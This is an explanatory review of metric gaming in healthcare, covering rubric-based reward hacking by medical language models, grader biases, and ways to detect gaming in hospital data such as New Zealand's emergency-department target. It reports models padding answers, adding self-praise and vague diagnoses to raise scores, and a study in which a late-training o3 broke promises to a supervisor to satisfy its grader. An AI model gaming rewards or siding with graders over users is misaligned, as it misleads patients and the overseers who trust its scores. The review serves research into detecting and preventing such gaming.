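*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether this happens by training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 under the ordinary rubrics, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 under separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training.

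After training, the model wrote about four times as much. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. In another case, it first advised calling 911 after more than 2,000 characters.

The researchers also showed that they could have predicted the problem. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed.

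| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 |

Removing the most important advice lowered the reward by no more than rewording might change it. A model could more than offset that loss by naming one extra item.

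Length alone does not explain the loss. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. Appropriateness rose to 34.9 when they kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Their full method, which also withholds credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8 and had better coverage than ordinary rubric training.

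Both figures are still well below the untrained model's 54.1. This comparison is a little unfair to the trained models, because the untrained one gave cautious answers that met few of the ordinary rubrics' criteria. But when two judge models compared answers without a rubric, they also preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on ordinary rubrics, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

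### Bad graders and incomplete checklists

A model can exploit a grader's mistakes or a rubric's omissions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on 12,519 medical questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. They then had a panel of three models, more capable than the graders, check the graders' decisions.

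At regular points during training, the researchers looked at criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With the weak grader, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size: giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treating an implied point as stated, and accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but only about a seventh as many.

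A better grader did not solve the second problem. When the panel used the rubric to compare answers to medical questions, it preferred those of the model trained with the strong grader 85.8% of the time. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored about 1.1 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

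Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' one-sidedness may be responsible. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up separate points, and both explanations could be true. Grouping the same criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, so a second cause could explain much of the rest.

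Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried to fill the gap in the rubrics. They split each answer into units of about one sentence and measured precision, the share of units that were both necessary and correct. If precision and coverage count equally, their reward is:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

An answer that covers 80% of the rubric but has only 20% useful sentences scores 0.32, while one that covers 60% with 60% useful sentences scores 0.60. Padding therefore no longer raises the score.

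When the model was trained on coverage alone, its answers beat the original model's in only 10.6% of comparisons on one set of medical questions and 22.1% on HealthBench. Adding precision to the reward raised these figures to 68.0% and 74.1% and left coverage about the same.

All three studies trained small Qwen models on rubrics from the same collection, RubricHub, so they are not fully independent, and the collection's flaws may account for part of their results. But Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in HealthBench's own rubrics, which physicians wrote, so the problem is probably not unique to RubricHub.

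A model can also learn to exploit grader biases unrelated to medicine. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for answers containing self-praise. The model learned to include self-praise, and its HealthBench score was 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. On the medical task, the model did not learn to exploit a similar bonus for a particular format, possibly because it rarely produced that format by chance.

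### Would clinicians agree that the answers got worse?

Language models made the final comparisons in the three rubric studies, so they do not show that clinicians' ratings fell. This limitation matters less if the models' judgments closely match clinicians' judgments, but the evidence on that is mixed.

*MedHELM* (2025) found that a jury of language models agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison used only 56 answers, so the margin of error is wide. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 between physicians' and a model's scores for patient intake notes on one of its two datasets.

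*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that model judges usually chose the same best AI tool as specialists but ranked the rest differently. The average correlation with specialists was 0.47 for the best-aligned judge and −0.07 for a panel of judges. This may be because the tools were close in quality, which makes any ranking harder to reproduce. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a model judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

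Model judges tend to favour long answers, which makes the rubric results more believable. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to 620 questions from practising physicians, and an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher. If the judges in the rubric studies shared this bias, it would have helped the long-winded trained models, but they still lost when the judges did not have the rubric. However, Mahmoud and colleagues had asked their panel to rate conciseness, which may have counteracted the bias.

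Length also affects comparisons between commercial models. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a length adjustment designed for HealthBench Professional, a version of the benchmark based on clinicians' questions. The adjustment deducts about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment, but GPT-5.6 Sol led by 59.1 to 57.8 after it. A modest penalty for length can therefore change which model a hospital would choose. The reversal does not show that either model hacked a reward, since an answer can be long for good reasons.

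### Diagnoses and X-ray reports

Models that produce diagnoses have also exploited their scores in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case, to increase the chance of a match. Others gave diagnoses so vague that the grader accepted them for many different diseases. The researchers penalized both. To detect vagueness, they checked each answer against diagnoses that doctors had considered and rejected in the same case. They treated an answer as too vague if it also matched most of those.

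In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), small models that answered medical questions gave answers without showing the required reasoning, or ignored the required format. A reward that also scored reasoning and format reduced both problems while keeping accuracy good.

A score can also encourage brevity in AI-generated X-ray reports. One common measure, RadGraph F1, extracts the clinical findings from a generated report and compares them with those in a radiologist's report. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training a model on RadGraph F1 improved only that measure and made the reports very short, while three other rewards improved all the measures. RadGraph F1 combines coverage and precision much as Ryu's reward does. A short report that states only the safest findings may therefore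 score well, so including precision is no guarantee against gaming.

*REVA-PO* (2026) gives an example in which an incoherent string of medical keywords scored higher on the same measure than a clearer and more useful report, because grammar has little effect on the software that extracts findings.

Training against a model grader can still produce real improvements. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a chest X-ray. A second model judged from the checklist, without the image, whether it supported a sentence from a radiology report. On X-rays from new patients, training improved how well the checklists separated true sentences from false ones by 12.6 and 11.8 percentage points, as measured by two checkers not used in training.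 For one of these checkers, the study could not rule out a substantial rise in false alarms.

The size of the gain depended on how a checker treated findings that the checklist didn't mention. In one set of patients, the researchers rewrote the checklists so that every unmentioned finding counted as absent, as it had during training. The gain then rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points with the checker used in training but fell from 7.0 to 3.1 with an independent one. When a checklist didn't mention a finding, the share of correct statements such as "no pleural effusion" that a checker accepted ranged from 1% to 97% across eight models. A hospital could therefore get very different results from the same checklists by changing the checker.

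### Siding with the grader

If training rewards length, a model can learn to write long answers without representing the grader at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for something more deliberate, which is whether a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI used versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

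| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. It broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so the documents mainly made the other copy more honest. In separate coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader over users and developers.

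The tests covered coding and honesty, not medicine. They show that this kind of training can teach a model to put what its grader rewards ahead of what the user asks for, but not that any clinical model does this. If one did, it might write a full note when the doctor asked for three lines, because it predicts that graders will reward completeness.

### Language models that score quality measures

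Hospitals are also testing language models as graders of their own care, including on SEP-1, a Medicare measure of whether patients with severe sepsis received a bundle of recommended care. A patient's care passes only if it meets every requirement, and *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a 63-step process for checking this in the chart. It also cites an estimate that manual reporting of quality measures costs US hospitals more than $15.4 billion.

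UC San Diego Health (2024) reported that a language model agreed with manual reviewers 90% of the time in a test on 100 charts. That is promising, but it does not show that a hospital's score would be right. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports average hospital compliance of about 49%. Suppose manual reviewers pass 49 of 100 patients and the model disagrees about ten. The hospital's rate stays at 49% if the model wrongly passes five and wrongly fails five, but rises to 59% if it wrongly passes all ten, even though agreement is 90% in both cases. Some of the disagreements may also be corrections, because parts of SEP-1 are subjective and reviewers can make mistakes.

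The same health system then ran a trial of feedback from the model. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, describes how researchers randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians to receive feedback on their SEP-1 compliance or to carry on as usual. The main outcome was compliance, which physicians could raise by treating patients better or by documenting treatment more fully. The trial also tracked experts' agreement with the model, intensive care admissions, and deaths within 30 days, the last of which fuller documentation would not change.

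A language model that only answers questions about a chart has no reward to hack. A hospital could still game the metric by repeatedly adjusting the model's instructions until the hospital's compliance rate rose, much like a hospital that uses software to find more diagnoses to bill for.

### When similar models write the notes and score them

A hospital might use one language model to draft its notes and a related one to score them. Ansari and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how this could bias the scores. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the rank each of eight models gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight favoured their own answers, by 1.2 places out of eight on average and by 2.9 in the most extreme case. Removing the rubric made little difference, and showing the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced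 the bias, so they were probably responding to a familiar style rather than to a name. The bias was about half as large when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients.

This might inflate a hospital's quality scores, but that is conjecture. Suppose a note-writing model often writes "patient reassessed after fluids", and a related model accepts this as proof of a proper reassessment, where a human reviewer would want a time and an examination. Measured compliance would rise without any change in care or any intention to cheat. But Ansari's judges ranked answers by overall quality, while a SEP-1 reviewer mostly looks for facts, such as when a nurse started antibiotics, so a shared style should matter less. Any effect would probably be largest in the subjective parts of the measure.

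The risk would be greater if a developer used the scoring model's verdicts as the reward for training the note-writing model. The rubric experiments suggest that the note-writing model would learn to mention whatever the scoring model checks for. In about a third of the grading mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found, the grader credited something that an answer only implied. In a chart review, a scoring model that made the same mistake could pass a patient's care because the note implied a reassessment that nobody had done.

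## How can gaming be detected in the data?

Gaming often leaves traces in data that a hospital or insurer already holds. Analysts can look for an unexpectedly large number of cases just inside a limit (threshold bunching), for diagnoses that rise without a matching rise in treatment (discordance), or for disagreement between a score and independent measures (triangulation). They can also check a random sample of records by hand. Each test misses some kinds of gaming and sometimes gives false positives. The most detailed example, from a target for emergency departments in New Zealand, predates today's AI tools.

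### Too many patients just inside the limit

In 2009 the New Zealand government told hospitals that 95% of emergency patients should leave the department within six hours, whether they went home, to a ward or to another hospital. Staff recorded each patient's arrival and departure times, and nobody independent checked them.

Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, examined four hospitals that handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits. They looked for three signs of gaming:

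- **Final digits.** Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% should have stayed exactly 360, the last minute that meets the target. A much higher share suggests that staff wrote down 360 for people who stayed longer.
- **A spike before the limit.** The researchers sorted the stays of patients admitted to wards into 15-minute blocks and compared the block that ends at six hours with its neighbours.
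- **Very short stays.** Many stays of 15 minutes or less suggest that a hospital is counting patients whom the emergency department never treated.

They measured the spike as follows:

spike = share in 346–360 minutes − average of the shares in 331–345 and 361–375 minutes

If the three blocks in order hold 4%, 9% and 2% of patients, the spike is 6 percentage points.

| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Spike in 2012 | Excess of 360s, 2011–2012 |
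|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Over 8 points | Very high |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | About 4 points | Moderate |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | About 4 points | Moderate |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | About 4 points | Very high |

In 2009, only Hospital 2, which had set its own six-hour target a year earlier, had a visible spike. *Games People Play* (Lines, 2020), a commentary on the study, reports that the share of stays recorded as exactly 360 minutes ranged from 11% to 38%.

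Interviews supported the figures. Without being asked about gaming, staff at all four hospitals described "clock-stopping", which meant recording patients as gone while they were still in the department. One person at Hospital 2 considered the practice unsafe.

The interviews matter because the numbers alone don't prove gaming. Staff who know about a deadline may hurry to meet it, so that patients really do leave just before six hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used bunching to study a four-hour limit in England and found that the limit shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14%, although doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Recording false departure times could not have reduced mortality, so at least part of the change in England was probably real.

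Hurrying can also trigger the final-digit test, even when every record is accurate. Suppose staff rush, so that four times as many patients leave in each minute up to the limit as in each minute after it. Then 360 will account for 4 of every 13 stays between 360 and 369 minutes, or 31%. A better check is to compare 360 with 358 and 359, which also meet the target. Hurrying should raise all three, while writing down a convenient number raises mainly 360. Habitual rounding would also raise 360, but it would produce similar peaks at five and seven hours and would have done so before the target existed.

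The spike formula can also overestimate falsification. If each block would normally hold 5% of patients, but staff record 3% of patients as leaving in the block before the limit when they left in the block after it, the recorded shares become 5%, 8% and 2%. The formula then gives 4.5 percentage points, although staff falsified the times of only 3% of patients.

Bunching tests miss gaming that happens far from the limit. In 2012, Hospital 4 recorded 24% of its emergency patients as staying less than 15 minutes. Most had been referred by their family doctors and went straight to a short-stay unit, a ward for observation or brief treatment. That can be good care, but counting them as emergency visits made the target easier to reach. The effect may have been small by the end of 2012, because even if all the patients who overstayed were among the other 76%, about 97% of that group were recorded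 as meeting the limit.

Combining data from different hospitals can also hide gaming. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments*, the protocol for the wider research project, discusses an analysis of English hospitals that found no harmful effects from the four-hour target. It points out that hospitals probably game in different ways, so the effects may cancel out or disappear in national figures. Analysts should therefore test each hospital separately, but more tests mean more false alarms. With 50 patients in the ten-minute window, chance alone will put nine or more at 360 minutes about 6% of the time.

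All of these tests need individual patients' times. The New Zealand Government's *Health targets* (2026) reports that 76.3% of patients left within six hours between April and June 2026, up from 73.9% a year earlier, but that percentage alone cannot show whether stays are bunching again.

### Diagnoses without consequences

A false diagnosis changes only the patient's record, while a real illness usually has other consequences, such as a treatment, an abnormal test result or a higher risk of death. An analyst can choose one of these as a companion measure and check whether it still accompanies the diagnosis, as BCBSA did when it compared anaemia codes with transfusions.

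Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, turned this idea into an estimate of how many recorded diagnoses are false. Suppose that in records we trust, 70% of people with a condition take a certain drug, compared with 10% of people without it, a gap of 60 points. At a hospital under suspicion, the gap is only 45 points. Then:

share of diagnoses that are false = (60 − 45) ÷ 60 = 25%

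This works because the hospital's diagnosed patients are a mixture of people who have the condition and people who don't. If a quarter of them don't have it, 55% of the group will take the drug (three-quarters of 70% plus a quarter of 10%), which is 45 points above the undiagnosed patients. The full method also adjusts for differences between patients, such as age and earlier illnesses.

The companion should depend strongly on the condition. If the gap in the trusted records is 60 points, a one-point error in measuring the hospital's gap changes the estimate by less than 2 percentage points, but if the gap is only 4 points, the same error changes it by 25 percentage points. The companion should also be something the hospital would not produce just to support the code. A cheap blood test is a poor choice, because software that suggests a diagnosis could suggest the test at the same time.

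The comparison group should be similar patients in a setting where nobody gains from the diagnosis. Zapzalka and colleagues studied people who had moved from traditional Medicare to private Medicare Advantage plans, using traditional Medicare as the trusted source and death during the year as the companion. They found significant misreporting of two diagnoses that affected payment, including malnutrition, which the government later removed from its payment formula. To check the method, they also applied it to two diagnoses that do not affect payment and found no significant misreporting. They examined one diagnosis by insurer, and two of the five companies had misreporting rates clearly above zero.

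Hospitals also have a reason to code intensively in traditional Medicare, so it is an imperfect standard. If its records contain false diagnoses, the method will underestimate misreporting in the private plans.

The method can also flag honest correction as gaming. Suppose a hospital starts recording mild but real cases, which make up a quarter of its diagnoses, and only 30% of these patients need the drug. Overall, 60% of diagnosed patients now take it, a gap of 50 points, and the formula gives a false-diagnosis rate of 17% even though every diagnosis is real. Zapzalka and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the condition has the same effect on similar patients in both sets of records. Users of the method should check whether the new cases are milder, for example by looking at laboratory values.

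A comparison group helps test some of the other explanations that hospitals offer. The AHA cites an ageing population and simple cases moving out of hospital, and both should also affect comparison hospitals that serve similar patients.

Even a rough version of the test might help investigators decide where to look. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) used a related method to rank US states by apparent upcoding. States with more for-profit hospitals relative to non-profit ones tended to rank higher, which fits a common suspicion that profit drives upcoding. But this does little to confirm the ranking, because the correlation was only 0.27, just short of statistical significance, and few of the other state characteristics compared had a stronger one.

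### Comparing the score with independent measures

Triangulation means comparing the score people are trying to raise with measures they are not trying to raise. The English badge study did this with human audits and gel orders. *New Zealand's emergency department target* (Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues, 2017) compared two measures of how long emergency patients stayed at the same four hospitals. The reported stay ended when a patient moved to a short-stay unit, as the target's rules allowed, while the total stay included time in that unit.

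| Median stay, in hours | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four hospitals, reported | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| All four hospitals, total | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Hospital 4, reported | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Hospital 4, total | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The reported stay and the total stay both fell between 2008 and 2010, so patients really were moving through faster. Clock-stopping near six hours is very unlikely to have caused the drop, because it does not affect a median well below six hours. After 2010 the reported stay kept falling, but the total stay did not. At Hospital 4 the slowest quarter of patients had total stays of at least 12.9 hours in 2012, the same as in 2008, while the equivalent figure for reported stays fell from 9.8 hours to 5.0.

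The gap between the two versions does not measure gaming. A patient who needs watching overnight may be much better off in a short-stay unit than in a crowded emergency department, yet an hour in either place adds the same amount to the total stay. Staff told the interviewers that they moved some patients to avoid missing the target, but the times do not show how many moves had a medical reason.

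Differences in definitions can look like gaming or hide it. Hospital 1 had the largest spike near six hours, but its reported and total stays were identical in every year. That probably means the researchers had no short-stay data for it, not that it never moved patients out to stop the clock. The two New Zealand papers also seem to count Hospital 4's patients differently. In the later paper, 24% of them left within 15 minutes in 2012, but in the earlier one, three-quarters stayed at least 2.2 hours. Both could be true only if almost nobody stayed between 15 minutes and 2.2 hours.

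Even the target is easy to misread. Lines describes it as a limit on the time before a clinician treats the patient, but the six hours run until the patient leaves. A patient treated after one hour who leaves after eight would meet the target under the first definition but miss it under the second. A hospital's figures under the two definitions might therefore differ widely without any gaming. Before interpreting a gap, analysts should make sure both measures cover the same patients, events and period, as the researchers in Jerusalem did when they trained an observer to count the same entries and exits as the bracelets.

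An independent measure can also be too imprecise to show whether a score has been gamed. Suppose better hand hygiene would prevent two of a ward's ten infections a year. The annual count could easily vary by three by chance, so a year without a drop in infections would be only weak evidence that the hygiene score was gamed. Data from many wards or several years would be more useful.

### How many records to audit

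In a random audit, reviewers check a sample of records against better evidence, such as a patient's full chart. Unlike the other tests, an audit can find false records that form no pattern. The sample size needed depends heavily on the question the audit is meant to answer.

If 5% of a large set of records are invalid, each record drawn at random has a 95% chance of being valid. The chance that all 59 records in a random sample are valid is 0.95^59, or about 5%. An audit of 59 randomly chosen records therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one invalid record.

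| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Are any invalid, if the true rate is 5%? | 59 |
| The same, if reviewers recognise only 70% of invalid records | 85 |
| What is the rate, to within 2 points either way, if it is near 5%? | About 460 |
| What is the rate, to within 1 point either way, if it is near 5%? | About 1,830 |
| Has the rate risen from 5% to 10%? | About 430 before and 430 after |
| Are any invalid, if one of 20 equal units has a 10% rate and the rest have none? | 598 |

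(The first, second and last rows give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The row about a rise gives an 80% chance of detecting it.)

An audit of 59 records is too small to estimate the rate of invalid records well. If it finds one invalid record, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 9%, so the hospital could have a trivial problem or a serious one.

Gaming confined to one unit is harder to find in a hospital-wide sample because records from the other units dilute it. In the last row of the table, only 0.5% of the hospital's records are invalid, and a sample of 59 from the whole hospital has only about a 26% chance of including one. If a bunching or discordance test has already pointed to the right unit, a sample of 29 records from that unit is enough for a 95% chance of including an invalid one. But auditing only that unit can't show whether there is gaming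 in the rest of the hospital.

A small sample can be convincing when the problem is large. In the anaemia audit that Wennberg and colleagues describe, fewer than 20% of cases met the criteria. If reviewers had checked only 30 randomly chosen charts and found six valid cases, the true share of valid cases would still probably be below 40%, so most of the codes would be wrong.

Reviewers' mistakes produce false alarms. If they wrongly reject 3% of valid records, an audit of 59 records has an 83% chance of finding at least one "invalid" record at a hospital where every record is correct. Having two people independently review each rejected record would reduce false alarms. A record that really is invalid may still result from an innocent mistake. Random mistakes should lower payments or scores about as often as they raise them, so errors that nearly all favour the hospital are more suspicious.

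Audits miss gaming when the evidence reviewers rely on is also wrong. A reviewer who reads only the emergency department's notes will accept a false departure time, but the receiving ward's record of the patient's arrival could expose it. The same problem arises if an AI scribe records a lung examination that never happened and a coding tool bills for it. The note and the bill agree, so the reviewer would need a recording of the visit or the patient's account to find the error.

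The other limitation is cost. *Beyond Targets* acknowledges that independent checks are obviously appealing but points out that they add the expense of collecting data about data collection. At 20 minutes per record, reviewing 59 records takes about 20 hours and reviewing 1,830 takes about 610 hours.

### When the software changes

A hospital that uses AI can also check whether a score changed when a tool was switched on or updated, because it can find out the exact date. Analysts can plot the score week by week, extend the earlier trend past that date, and see whether the score jumps or starts to climb faster. They should do the same for the companion measure. A jump in diagnoses in the week of an update, with no change in treatment or laboratory results, would justify an audit of charts from before and after.

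Timing alone can mislead, because new coding rules, staff training or a change in the mix of patients may coincide with the new software. A hospital may also buy a tool after an unusually bad period, as some of BioVigil's customers may have done. If doctors take up the tool slowly over a year, even a large effect may not show as a visible jump.

Introducing a tool in different units at different times gives much stronger evidence. Suppose a hospital switches on a coding tool in three wards, three months apart, and new coding rules take effect in June. The table shows the share of each ward's stays that staff code as complex.

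| Ward | Tool switched on | January–February | March–May | June–August | September–November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March | 50% | 55% | 57% | 57% |
| B | June | 50% | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| C | September | 50% | 50% | 52% | 57% |

A before-and-after comparison in ward B would suggest that the tool caused a rise of seven points. But wards A and C, where nothing about the tool changed in June, both rose by two points that month, so the tool probably accounts for only five of the seven. The other wards also rose by five points when their turn came. For an outside event to produce this pattern, it would have to happen three times, each time in the right ward. The evidence is strongest if the hospital chooses the order of the wards at random, because managers might otherwise start with wards already improving.

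The opening of short-stay units in New Zealand provides a rough natural experiment. Hospital 2 opened an observation unit in 2008, and Hospitals 3 and 4 opened larger emergency departments with more short-stay space in 2011. Signs of gaming increased earlier at Hospital 2 than at the other two, where they increased after the new departments opened. Hospitals 3 and 4 had planned their new buildings before the target existed, so pressure to meet it did not determine when they opened. However, two of the three openings came in the same year, and the new buildings brought more staff as well as more beds. Hospital 1 had the largest spike with only a few observation beds, so the extra space cannot have been the only cause.

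A staggered introduction can show that a tool raised a score, but not whether the rise was due to gaming. The UCSF study of AI scribes has the same limitation. In the example above, reviewers would still have to check whether the additional complex stays were real.

Updates are harder to study if a vendor changes the software for every customer on the same night. A hospital could ask to keep the old version in randomly chosen units for a few weeks and have reviewers check charts from both groups without knowing which version was used. If the old version made invalid suggestions 5% of the time and the new one 10%, the reviewers would need about 430 charts from each group for a good chance of noticing the difference, and more if charts from the same unit tended to share errors.

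## Which monitoring designs reduce gaming?

Checking the score against a measure that nobody is trying to raise is the best supported of the designs proposed for limiting gaming. It doesn't remove the temptation to game, but it has exposed misleading scores in several hospitals. Hiding measures or frequently changing them makes sense in economic models, but there is little evidence from hospitals that it works. In the closest large trial, surprise inspections in Denmark made no difference.

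### Measures that nobody is trying to raise

A held-out measure is one that a programme uses to check its results but never to train software, set staff pay or rank anyone, so nobody has much reason to distort it.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied Chinese factories whose managers observed how much each worker produced but not how well. The researchers hired inspectors to check quality in secret. When the factories began paying by quantity, workers sacrificed quality to produce more. The inspections revealed this loss of quality, which the managers' own figures would have missed.

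In health care, the infection control team's audits on the English ward and the total length of stay in New Zealand's emergency departments both came close to being held-out measures. Each showed that a score was misleading, but neither case shows that people game less when they know such a check exists.

The ideal held-out measure is an outcome, but infection counts are noisy even for a whole hospital. If a hand hygiene programme cut infections from 200 a year to 180, the difference between the totals for the three years before and the three years after would still be less than twice its standard error. Evaluators therefore have to rely mainly on an independent count of hand cleaning in the early years, although infection counts could still reveal a very large failure.

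Outcome measures can also be distorted. For example, a ward that sends fewer samples to the laboratory will record fewer infections. Once a hospital finds a held-out measure that works, its managers may want to include it in a bonus scheme or a vendor's contract, but it would then no longer be useful as a check.

Hospitals use balancing measures to detect harm caused by improving the main score. For hand hygiene, these might be complaints of sore skin or the number of times reminders interrupt patient care. Managers may, however, choose a balancing measure that was never likely to get worse. A limit can also become a target. Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Similarly, if a hospital allows five reminders an hour, its software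 may usually send five.

### Several measures instead of one

If a school's score depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art have no weight in it. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a neglected subject can help, because it gives the subject some weight. Similarly, a hospital that scores cleaning at the door could also score cleaning at the bedside.

Extra measures help only if they fail in different ways. If badge compliance, dispenser presses and responses to reminders all come from one badge system, the same trick could raise all three. An observer's count and a weekly weighing of soap and gel would be harder to fake together.

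Experiments on medical language models give this design some support. Ryu and colleagues improved answers by rewarding precision as well as coverage. But a second measure can have its own weaknesses, as the very short X-ray reports showed, so designers have to work out how people or software might game each measure.

Combining measures into a single score makes hospitals easier to compare but can hide problems. Suppose nurses clean their hands on 80% of occasions and doctors on 40%, and each group accounts for half of the occasions. The overall rate is 60%. If both groups' rates fall by two percentage points while nurses' share of the occasions rises to three-quarters, the overall rate rises to 68%. Separate figures for nurses and doctors would show the decline.

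More measures mean more paperwork, and US hospitals already spend billions of dollars a year on reporting quality. In *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2022) recommend a "slate of metrics" along with outside audits, qualitative accounts and a say for the people most affected. Some of these methods could replace measurement. For example, asking ten nurses how they get a monitoring badge to turn green may be cheaper and more informative than adding a new sensor.

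### Secret and random measures

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of a subject the examiners would test, so that they would study all of it. In 2004, after hospitals in England's National Health Service had gamed its published performance indicators, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood similarly proposed making hospital assessments more random, even if this made them less transparent.

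Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when opaque incentives would help. In their version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model, only the worker knows which task is easier. With fixed, published pay rates, the worker does too much of the easier one. They propose announcing two possible pay schedules and choosing between them at random after the work is done.

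Suppose a nurse has ten hours to divide between a checklist and watching patients, and finds the checklist slightly easier.

| How the nurse spends the time | Pay at $50 an hour for both tasks | Pay if a coin toss sets one task at $90 an hour and the other at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours on the checklist | $500 | $900 or $100 |
| Five hours on each task | $500 | $500 |

At the published rates, the nurse loses nothing by choosing the easier task. With the coin toss, the average pay is still $500 for either plan, but only an even split guarantees that amount. A nurse who dislikes risk will therefore divide the time more evenly.

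People who dislike risk want higher pay for bearing the uncertainty of a random scheme. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme is better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak to make them balance the two tasks, or if the employer has little need for balance. A random scheme can be better if, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task.

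This remedy discourages people from neglecting a task but doesn't stop them from faking one. If the nurse can tick boxes without doing the checks and can also invent notes about watching patients, the hospital gains nothing from an even split between the two kinds of faking. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) studies a form of gaming closer to faking, in which people exploit the rules of a test to look better than they are. In its model, randomising the order of the tests never helps deter them.

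Keeping the measure itself secret has other limits. Manheim points out that a hidden measure will not motivate staff to do anything useful unless they still understand the goal. Secrets also leak, so secrecy works best for a measure that a hospital uses once and then changes, like an exam paper, and is a poor fit for a badge that gives feedback all day.

A hospital could also choose its measures after the period being assessed, which Manheim calls post hoc specification. For example, managers might publish eight measures in January and announce that in December an outside panel will discard any that look gamed. Staff who game a measure could then gain nothing from it. However, whoever chooses can favour friends or justify a decision already made, so Manheim suggests letting them only drop or reweight measures announced in advance. Feedback also arrives too late to help anyone improve during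 the year.

All of these schemes can seem unfair to staff, which is a serious objection in hospitals. The nurses in northern England often gamed their badges because they thought the data were inaccurate or unjust, and a secret formula could make such distrust worse. Some evidence also suggests that obscure incentives work partly by confusing people. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports field and laboratory experiments in which complex pay schemes led workers to put in more effort than they would have if they had fully understood the incentives. Workers may object when they find out that a scheme has this effect, even if their employer likes it.

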